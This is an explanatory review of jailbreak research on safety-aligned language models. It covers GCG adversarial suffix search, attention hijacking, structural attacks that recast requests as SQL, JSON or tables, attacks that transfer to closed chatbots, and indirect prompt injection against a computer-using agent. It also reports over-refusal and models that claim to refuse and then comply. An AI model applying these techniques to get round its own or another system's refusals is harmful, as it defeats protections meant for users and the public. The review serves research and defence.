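# Structural adversarial attacks on safety-aligned language models, and how they differ from token-level jailbreaks

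## How safety-aligned models come to refuse

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to withhold. Token-level jailbreaks leave the forbidden request unchanged and add a string of text, often gibberish to a human, that a computer search has found to work. Structural attacks keep the request's meaning but change its form, for instance by recasting a question as a database query or a table with gaps. Both kinds of attack try to overcome the refusal behaviour that the model learned in training.

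Models learn to refuse through training called safety alignment. "Alignment" can mean any effort to bring AI systems into line with human values, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it in this field's usual, narrower sense of ensuring that a model does not generate harmful content.

### From predicting text to answering questions

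A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next, which Zou and colleagues write as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is therefore a product:

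$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each token of the answer depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal. The software may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random from the distribution, in which case the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. A refusal is a continuation that training has made more probable than the alternatives, and nothing in the formula marks any topic as forbidden.

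Those probabilities come mostly from pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next token over a huge body of text. Most developers don't disclose what that text contains, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's models were trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub. Most of the rest came from mathematical web pages, with a small share from scientific papers in LaTeX, a typesetting markup. The tables in the PDFs went in as HTML. A model that has learned to predict all this can continue a Python function or fill in a table as well as it can finish a paragraph of prose.

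At this point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur on web pages. To make it a chatbot, developers train it further on text formatted as conversations. The format, called the chat template, is a fixed arrangement of role markers and special tokens that turns a conversation into one sequence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content.

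*Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives a harmless example. The developer's standing instruction, known as the system message, tells a model named Zephyr to talk like a pirate. The user asks, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The model receives all of this as one string. The string starts with a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, and a token that closes the message. Next come a marker for the user role, the helicopter question, and another closing token. The string ends with a marker for the assistant role. The model continues the string as it would any other text, and writes a pirate's explanation that helicopters are not food. Without that last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

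*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on this layout, divides a template into five elements. In the helicopter example, the pirate instruction is the system message and the question is a user message. The labels for who is speaking are role markers, and the tokens that close each message are delimiters. The final, open-ended assistant marker is the element it calls a generation hint. The user of an ordinary chatbot writes only the user message, and the service supplies the rest.

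There is no standard chat template. Zephyr and Mistral-7B-Instruct were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model but mark turns differently. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records similar differences across other model families, which use quite different token sequences for the same role. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong control tokens makes performance drastically worse. A chat model learns to converse in one particular template, and its training examples of refusal normally use that template too.

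### Learning to refuse

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this for models that reason in writing before they answer. For the supervised stage, the developers attach the relevant safety policy to each sample request and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and train the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the older version of this method, the reward in the reinforcement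 stage depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Safety training uses far less data than pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the everyday chat version of Olmo 3 on about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000 (5%) came from safety collections. If each of these examples were 1,000 tokens long, a generous estimate, one pass through them would total 110 million tokens, or one for every 54,000 tokens of pre-training. The next stage, in which the model learns to prefer the better of two responses, used about 27,000 prompts from the same collections. Commercial developers may well use more, but few publish figures.

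Adding safety data can also reduce a model's general ability. The Olmo team tested additions to a base mixture of training examples on their previous model. Of the nine mixtures they compared, the one with extra safety data had the lowest average score on eight tests of general ability, 27.0 against 29.0 for the base mixture alone. This was one small trial, and other choices of data might have avoided the loss.

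WildJailbreak, one of the Olmo collections, holds about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). Some of the prompts are blunt harmful requests. Others disguise the request with tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. An automated system sorted these tactics into about 5,700 clusters and recombined them. The collection also includes harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in structure or style, which teach the model when not to refuse.

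Without such look-alikes, a model tends towards over-refusal, declining harmless requests. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may get a lecture on violence. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) summarises earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, who traced such mistakes to surface features of the wording. If a single word can make a model refuse a harmless request, a harmful request might plausibly avoid refusal by looking unfamiliar.

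Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI consider the line that models learn between complying and refusing to be brittle. They give the example of two prompts that ask for the same pyrotechnic calculations. OpenAI's o3, a model trained on refusals, answered the prompt that read like an engineering specification and refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions. The wording decided the outcome, although this is not a clear case of a jailbreak because a fireworks technician could have sent either prompt.

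Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in 2025, shifts attention from the request to the answer. Two scoring models rate each response between 0 and 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets little. The model gets the most reward by answering fully where the policy allows it, and otherwise by giving only general information or declining with a reason and a suggestion. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, a model trained this way gave safer answers to ambiguous requests than an otherwise matching model trained on refusals, and the two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests.

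### What a refusal looks like

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The classic form is a single sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes refusals ranging from brief, unexplained denials to longer responses that give reasons, point the user elsewhere or criticise the request.

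In the fullest recent study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models from six families, the newest from early 2026. They took the prompts from a safety benchmark and logs of real chats, and added no attack. The models replied without doing what the prompt asked in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. A separate safety filter blocked the remaining 2%. Compliance ranged from 8% for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode.

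A fair number of harmful requests therefore get through with no special effort. The rate varies widely by category. The models withheld what the prompt asked for 95% of the time for violent crimes, but only 47% of the time for specialised advice, which covers subjects such as medicine and law. Some of that advice is arguably fine to give.

Nine in ten of the refusals were explicit. Seventy percent gave a moral reason (harm, illegality or ethics), 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the model's own rules. More than half offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied a safer alternative, which OpenAI's newer reward encourages. Li and colleagues found apologies in over 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024 but in at most 4% of refusals from those of early 2026, so searching for "sorry" will now miss most refusals.

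They also judged each response by the help it gave rather than by what the model said it would do, because the two often differ. For example, a model may say that it cannot help and then help anyway.

Apart from the occasional outside filter, refusal is learned. The model is trained on many examples of requests that call for a refusal and extends the pattern to new requests, with varying success, rather than checking them against a list of banned subjects. It can therefore fail on inputs unlike its training examples, especially when pre-training has taught it to understand a form of input that safety training did not cover, a problem known as mismatched generalisation.

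### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's attack success rate and refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which at least one permitted attempt yields a harmful, relevant answer. The refusal rate is the share of attack prompts that the model explicitly declines.

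Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in text that the model will read while working for that user. The software developer Simon Willison describes a 2024 demonstration by Johann Rehberger against an early version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. Rehberger's web page contained a one-line instruction telling the model to download and start a program. Downloading a program is an everyday task, so a model that refuses every request for weapons could still follow the instruction.

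The underlying weakness is that a chat template puts the developer's instructions and the user's input into a single sequence. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that both reach the model in the same form. Role markers separate them, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has had to learn to follow them.

Authors use the term "prompt injection" differently. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* defines it as overriding the developer's instructions, which a user can do without a third party. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. Planted instructions are the indirect kind. Shen and colleagues apply the term to prompts that users write themselves to get harmful answers, which this report calls jailbreaks.

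Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can see. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* explains that, in the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker has only limited access. For a language model, white-box access means having the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads an openly released model such as Olmo 3 has this access. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output probabilities. Black-box access means sending text and reading the model's replies, which is all a commercial chatbot normally allows.

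## Token-level jailbreaks: how an optimised suffix works

The standard token-level jailbreak is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG adds a suffix to the request and chooses the suffix's tokens by repeated trial, using the model's weights to decide which changes to try. Many later token-level attacks keep GCG's objective but change part of its search.

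### The objective

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. A user types "Give me a pancake recipe" and the model declines. GCG keeps the request unchanged and searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". The search targets only this opening because a model that begins this way will probably go on to give the recipe.

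The search minimises a number called the loss, which is the negative log probability of the desired opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything the model reads, including the chat template, the request and the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$ tokens of the opening. The program may change only the suffix. The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand, and 0.7 if the probability is one in two.

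The optimisation targets the opening of the reply rather than a complete harmful answer. Any request has many possible answers, and a suffix that fits one of them exactly would be of little use for other requests. Targeting only the word "Sure" causes a different problem, because the search might find a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", to which "Sure" is a natural reply. Zou and colleagues therefore used an opening that repeats the request, which keeps the model on the subject.

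### The search

The search is hard because tokens are discrete. An attack on an image classifier can change every pixel slightly, but a token can only be swapped for another token. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, there are about 2.6 million ways to change one token. Testing them all would require running the model about 2.6 million times for each step of the search.

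For each position in the suffix, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss, and shortlists the best candidates. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get the true loss. It keeps the best swap and repeats the process from the new suffix. In the original experiments, a run tested 512 swaps at each of 500 steps, or about a quarter of a million in total.

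An older method called AutoPrompt worked almost the same way, but it picked one position in advance at each step, which made it much less effective. When Zou and colleagues used each method to find a single suffix for many requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests and the AutoPrompt suffix on 35%.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for a set of them (25 in the original work), adding each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also add up losses from several models. The attacker hopes that a suffix that works on all of these models will also work on one whose weights are private.

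### The results of 2023

GCG optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. These suffixes worked on 99 of the requests with Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. But a single suffix optimised for 25 requests did better on Llama-2 than the separate suffixes, working on 88% of those requests.

More alarmingly, the suffixes transferred to other models. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on Vicuna and a related open model, Guanaco, then sent them to commercial chatbots with 388 harmful requests. Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the detailed results are 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the plain requests. The figures with suffixes count a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. The best short suffix on its own succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5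 and 34.5% to GPT-4. Even with all four suffixes, the attack succeeded on just 2.1% of requests to Claude 2, compared with 47.9% to Claude 1.

GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target because the suffixes were optimised on Vicuna, a related model trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Success against the closed models rose during the first half of an optimisation run and then fell, even though the loss on the open models did not get worse. This looks like overfitting, where the search exploits quirks of the open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern when suffixes are reused on other requests. Suffixes with a high final loss, which had failed by the search's own measure, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for low-loss suffixes. The comparison covers only 15 suffixes from five models, so differences between the models could explain some of the gap.

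A smaller experiment from 2023 is also relevant to structural attacks. When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and nearly all of the attacks then succeeded. The suffix had not changed, so the wording of the request must also have mattered.

GCG prompts are easy to recognise because the suffix is usually a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares their perplexity with that of plain harmful requests. Perplexity is a score that rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model. On four small models, the plain requests averaged between 18 and 70, while GCG prompts scored from several hundred to several thousand. Perplexity filters, one of the simplest defences, screen for these high scores.

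The attacker also needs either the model's weights, to compute gradients, or many queries. An attacker with neither has to use a suffix optimised on another model, which may not work on the target.

### Where the suffix acts inside the model

The objective used to optimise the suffix does not explain how a string of gibberish overrides safety training. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked for an explanation in attention, the component of a language model that moves information from one token's position to another.

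Researchers computed 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and optimised each one for a single request. They then tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

A few tokens of the chat template sit between the suffix and the model's answer, closing the user's message and opening the assistant's turn. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that these tokens are critical using a test called attention knockout. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one later part of the sequence at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked the direct path to the opening words of the answer.

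The suffix evidently does more than make the model begin its answer with "Sure". To check whether the blocked attacks had failed only because that opening was missing, the researchers wrote it into the answer themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

They also ran the reverse experiment, known as patching. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests, then copied the attention output at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt text was unchanged. Patching therefore showed that this path, which knockout had found to be necessary, is usually also sufficient.

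To measure how strongly a suffix affects these tokens, the researchers defined a dominance score. Let $y$ be the vector that attention adds at the last template token in a given layer, and let $c$ be the part of $y$ that comes from the suffix. The score is

$$D = \frac{\langle c, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens in the sequence add up to 1, so $D$ is roughly the suffix's share of the total. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. The request's share fell to almost zero. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. The model starts its answer from a position that carries a lot of information about the suffix but very little about the harmful request. The model still answers the request, presumably because later tokens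 in the answer can attend to the request directly.

Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the correlation was a moderate 0.55 in the layer where it was clearest, which leaves much of the difference between strong and weak suffixes unexplained. The pattern held even among attacks that ended in refusal.

A defender can weaken the attack by suppressing the narrow path it depends on. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their size. Attack prompts that had worked 60% of the time then worked 9% of the time on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability dropped by at most about two points. But these prompts used existing suffixes, and an attacker who ran the search against the protected model might do better.

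### Better positions and better searches

GCG puts its tokens at the end of the prompt, and for years most researchers did the same. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran the search on five open models with the tokens either before or after the request. The better position varied by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prefix worked for 60% of requests and the suffix for 45%, while on Mistral-7B the suffix worked for 94% and the prefix for 71%. On the other three models, the gap was eight points or less.

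Strings optimised as suffixes on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end of the prompt. When the same strings were also tried at the start, and success in either position counted, the figure rose to 73%. A second try cannot lower the success rate, but a gain of 49 points suggests that testing the tokens in only one position can badly understate how well an attack transfers.

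The prefix results also complicate the hijacking explanation. When the adversarial tokens came before the request, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, but the jailbreak still worked. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the answer tokens, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what reaches the template tokens, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. However, the explanation for suffixes may not apply to prefixes.

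Optimised tokens can also go in the middle of a prompt. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong et al., 2026) inserted five tokens at every possible point in 50 harmful requests and ran a short search at each point on Llama-2-7B. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. The best point varied between requests, and good points tended to be where the inserted tokens drew strong attention from the closing template tokens, which fits the hijacking account fairly well. Choosing insertion points by this attention measure raised attack success by 14% on average over GCG and related attacks.

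*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced one run of 500 steps with ten short runs, then continued only the four most promising, for the same total number of steps. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. A single long run can settle early on a poor suffix and use its remaining steps to make small improvements to it.

The gradient may matter less than GCG's name implies. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared ordinary GCG with a version that proposes swaps at random. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The comparison used prompt injection on one small model, Qwen3-4B, so the result may not hold for jailbreaks in general. The random version still needs access to the model's probabilities to rank the proposed swaps.

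Speed has improved too. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) lets each position in the suffix hold a blend of many tokens, which a gradient can adjust smoothly. The method then gradually forces each blend towards a single token. A run took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate fell as the models grew, from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The researchers had little computing power, and Gemma's large vocabulary makes this kind of search harder, so a longer run might succeed more often on the bigger models.

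Those figures also count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This is far too generous, because a model can agree to a request and then fail to fulfil it. In another of their experiments, a short GCG run on Llama-2 produced replies without refusal phrases 76% of the time, but two automated judges found no harmful answers among them. Without any suffix, 39% of the replies lacked such phrases.

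*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) avoids running a new search for each request. It trained a small neural network on 1,686 GCG suffixes from Ben-Tov and colleagues' public collection to generate similar ones. The network produces 100 suffixes in 0.04 seconds, whereas GCG needed about six minutes per request. On Llama-2-13B, a single suffix worked for 5% of requests, but at least one of 100 worked for 96%. The success rate would presumably be much lower than 96% against a chatbot that suspended users after a few suspicious prompts.

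### Whether suffixes still transfer to closed models

GPT-3.5 remains a popular target, and suffixes still work on it. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix computed on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. A high success rate on a model this old is weak evidence about current ones. The table gives results for other closed models and, where the researchers tested it, includes the plain request for comparison.

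| Closed model | Study | Success with suffixes | Success with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | Zou and colleagues | 46.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude 2 | Zou and colleagues | 2.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Rajput and Subramanyam | 45% | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | Lian and colleagues | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Xiao and colleagues | 44.8% (GCG), 56.7% (improved search) | not given |
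| GPT-5 | Lian and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

The results for GPT-4o and Gemini look as bad as those of 2023, but they are hard to interpret. The GPT-4o figure counts an attack as successful if any of 100 attempts works. An earlier suffix generator succeeded between 1% and 22% of the time on the same model, also with 100 attempts, depending on which open models its training suffixes came from. For Gemini, nobody reported how often the model answers the same requests without an attack. GPT-4.1 answered about one in six requests without an attack, so some of Gemini's apparent failures may have nothing to do with the suffix.

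The zero success rate against GPT-5 reflects both the model and a separate content filter in the service through which Lian and colleagues reached it. In many cases the filter blocked an answer that the model had begun to write. Gibberish prompts failed, but GPT-5 was not immune to optimised prompts, since Lian and colleagues' own attack, which searches for readable text, succeeded on 18.7% of requests under the same conditions.

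Hofer and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on transfer, although they tested prompt injection, not refusal. They planted instructions in material an AI agent would read during a task, surrounded them with GCG strings computed on Qwen3-4B, and checked whether the agent obeyed. They kept only cases where the attack had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, so weak strings cannot explain failures on other models. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

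These results suggest that by late 2025, suffixes optimised on small open models mostly no longer worked on the leading closed models. None of the studies tested the successors to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is uncertain whether this is still true. The old suffixes are unlikely to have started working again, but a new search method could find ones that do.

Readable attacks worked somewhat better in the same experiments. Hofer and colleagues also had a language model write and revise the planted instructions, using only the target's replies as feedback. Against GPT-5, this succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and at least once on 30% of the tasks.

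An attacker needs a suffix to transfer between models only when the target model's weights are unavailable. Anyone can run the search directly on an open model. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed search algorithms that, with access to the weights, outperformed more than 30 published ones.

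## What makes an attack structural, and what the attacker is assumed to have

An attacker can change the form of a request, or the layout around it, through an ordinary chat window, without running a search algorithm. Researchers agree on the clear cases, such as a question rewritten as a database query, but disagree about which other attacks count as structural.

### Two definitions

*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of altering a harmful request into two classes. A content transformation changes the surface of the request but leaves it in natural language. Examples include paraphrase, translation, role-play and text encodings such as base64, which turns a sentence into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A structure transformation moves the request into a different syntax, and may also change how the model has to process it. The new syntax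 can be a data format such as JSON, a query language such as SQL, predicate logic or an invented language. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each invent a language, then put its definition in the prompt so that the target model could learn it there.

Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) define structural attacks this way because they think refusals learned in one natural-language wording usually carry over to another wording but not to an unfamiliar syntax, a case of mismatched generalisation. In the published version, they describe the attack as shifting prompts "out of distribution" relative to typical natural language. Their definition therefore assumes a particular explanation of why the attacks work.

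*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses three levels instead of two. Character-level changes obscure the text, for instance by encoding it or replacing letters with similar-looking numbers. Despite the name, this level also covers splitting words and translating whole sentences. Context-level changes add material such as a fictional scenario or a list of unrelated tasks. Structure-level changes put the request into what the researchers call an uncommon text-organisation structure, which differs from prose in being non-linear and having its own notation and labelled parts.

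Their harmless example is a cake recipe written as a tree in nested brackets. The root is "bake cake", and its branches are preparing the ingredients, mixing the batter and baking, with smaller steps such as cracking eggs under them. The brackets show which step belongs to which, as word order and phrases like "first" and "after that" would in prose.

Li and colleagues tested twelve structures, including trees, flowcharts, HTML tables, Python classes and JSON. Olmo 3's pre-training data shows that few of these are rare in pre-training. Calling them "uncommon" makes more sense if it means less common than prose, or uncommon in the requests used for safety training, where they are presumably much scarcer.

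The two attacks also treat the words of the request differently. In StructTransform, a second language model rewrites the request, scattering parts of the original sentence across fields or clauses. The basic StructuralSleight attack keeps the request word for word in one field of a ready-made template and has the target model fill in the other fields. Li and colleagues attribute the basic attack's limited success to the harmful text remaining visible.

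### One request in three forms

No model has any reason to refuse "List three rivers in France". As an SQL query, the request becomes:

```sql
SELECT name FROM rivers WHERE country = 'France' LIMIT 3;
```

As a table with blank cells, it becomes:

| River | Country |
|---|---|
| | France |
| | France |
| | France |

All three versions call for the same answer, for example the Loire, the Seine and the Dordogne. The query and the table keep the subject, the country and the number, but not the grammar of the original sentence. "List" becomes a keyword in the query, and empty cells replace it in the table. "Three" becomes a limit in the query and the number of rows in the table. "In France" becomes a filter in the query and a pre-filled column in the table.

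The task has changed too. An SQL query normally instructs a database program, but here there is no database, so the model has to use what it learned in training to write out what such a program would return. With the table, the model has to complete a half-finished document. This seems to be what Yoosuf and colleagues mean when they write that a structure transformation can alter a prompt's "computational logic".

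Even in this simple case, the rewrite changes the meaning slightly. The Rhône flows through France but rises in Switzerland, so a database that allows only one country per river might list it under Switzerland and leave it out of the rivers in France. This hardly matters for a geography question, but a longer request has more conditions that a rewrite can alter or drop.

A StructuralSleight-style version would keep the whole sentence, perhaps as the title of the table, and leave the cells beneath it blank.

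### The attacker's goal

Yoosuf and colleagues state the goal formally. Let $p$ be a harmful request, $\varphi$ a transformation and $M$ the target model, and write $p \oplus \varphi$ for the transformed request. Every possible response falls into either a harmful set $\mathcal{R}_h$ or a benign set $\mathcal{R}_b$. The attacker looks for a $\varphi$ such that

$$M(p \oplus \varphi) \in \mathcal{R}_h$$

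This formula omits the condition that the transformation must keep the request's meaning. As written, an attacker could satisfy it by swapping $p$ for some unrelated harmful request that the model happens to answer. The text around the formula is stricter, and requires a response that fully satisfies the original prompt. *CodeMimicry* (2026), a study of attacks that use code completion, writes the condition into the transformation itself, which has to preserve the intent of the original request. With both conditions explicit, the attacker looks for a $\varphi$ such that

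$$\operatorname{meaning}(p \oplus \varphi) = \operatorname{meaning}(p) \quad \text{and} \quad M(p \oplus \varphi) \in \mathcal{R}_h(p)$$

where $\mathcal{R}_h(p)$ contains only the harmful responses that answer $p$.

The second condition is much easier to check than the first. A judge, either a person or another model, compares the response with the original request. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, that the judge should not see the transformed prompt, because its form may have changed too much to show what the attacker wanted. In a later formula in the survey, however, the judge does receive the transformed prompt. In the rivers example, a judge who knows only the plain sentence can mark the Loire, the Seine and the Dordogne as correct, whichever form the question took.

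Checking the answer also catches many failures of the first condition, because a model that misreads a garbled query usually returns something useless. But a prompt can ask for something different from the original request and still elicit the forbidden material, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the transformation kept the meaning.

### What the attacker has

A threat model sets out what an attacker can see and do. In theirs, Yoosuf and colleagues assume the attacker has black-box access, like an ordinary customer. The attacker can't alter the model's weights, system message or conversation history, and needs no special knowledge of how the model works. The provider's safety measures stay on.

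The researchers reached the larger models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting the models. OpenRouter, the host and the developer may each apply a filter, and the researchers couldn't tell which filters were active. Some requests may therefore have failed because of a filter rather than the model's training.

*CodeMimicry* makes similar assumptions and also rules out access to logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses "black-box" more loosely, to include attackers who can see output probabilities, which are very useful for a token search. Structural attacks need only text, so they count as black-box under either definition. Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot write the opening words of the model's answer. Attackers who control role markers or the required output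 format also have more power than this threat model grants.

In StructTransform, the attacker has a helper model that receives instructions, a few worked examples and the harmful request, and returns the request in the new syntax. Yoosuf and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 because it was good at the task, cheap, and did not refuse. GPT-4o and Claude refused to rewrite harmful requests in this way. The attacker therefore needs access to a second model with weaker refusals, which is fairly easy to get because capable open models are free to download.

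The researchers paid $0.28 per million output tokens and capped an ordinary rewrite at 1,024 tokens, so the output for ten rewrites would have cost at most about 0.3 US cents. StructuralSleight's basic attack doesn't need a helper, because it puts the request straight into a fixed template.

The attacker can also try again. Yoosuf and colleagues allowed up to ten rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. They set the target model to always choose its most probable token, so its responses varied almost entirely because the helper's rewrites did. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) allowed 20 attempts and sampled randomly from both the helper and the target. Neither set-up accounts for the possibility that the attacker's account is suspended.

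The StructTransform attacker is also allowed to adapt to the target's replies, but the experiments make little use of this. The benchmark's "adaptive attack" tries a fixed set of eight versions of each request and succeeds if any one of them works. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a more adaptive method, PAIR, in which one language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a score for it, and then writes a better prompt. An attacker who revised structured prompts in this way might need fewer attempts.

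The assumption that a provider's filters are running fails for models that people run on their own computers. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that these models usually lack the moderation and abuse detection of a commercial service. An attacker who runs a model locally also has its weights and could use GCG, but a structural attack doesn't require a search.

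### How this compares with a token search

Structural attacks usually take far less computation to prepare than token-level ones. Xu and colleagues measured how many tokens thirteen attacks used against Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The attack that used the fewest, about 890, places the request in a code template and took 15 seconds. The one that used the most, 444,000, searches for a suffix and took 11 minutes. Xu and colleagues call this search white-box in their text but list it as black-box, with the help of a second model, in their comparison of methods. The figures are therefore better evidence of the resources needed for searching than of those needed for any particular kind of access.

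| | Token-level attack | Structural attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker varies | Individual tokens added to an unchanged request | The syntax, data format or layout of the request |
| Access to the target | Weights for GCG, probabilities for some other searches, text only for a suffix found elsewhere | Text only |
| Cost per request | About 256,000 trials for a full GCG search, one query for a reused suffix | Up to ten rewrites and ten queries in StructTransform |
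| Readability | Usually gibberish | Readable to someone who knows the format |
| Must the target understand a new form? | No, the request stays in plain language | Yes, if the attacker has rewritten the request |

The row on cost slightly overstates the advantage of structural attacks. An attacker can search once for a suffix that works on many requests, or copy a published suffix without searching at all, although the copied suffix may not transfer to the target.

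The main practical weakness of a structural attack is that the target model must understand the prompt. Llama 3.2-90B sometimes responded to Yoosuf and colleagues' SQL prompts with only a run of dashes. Li and colleagues didn't try their more complex combinations on GPT-3.5, because it handles elaborate encodings poorly. A weak model may therefore be safe from some of these attacks because it can't follow them, and it would lose that protection as it improved.

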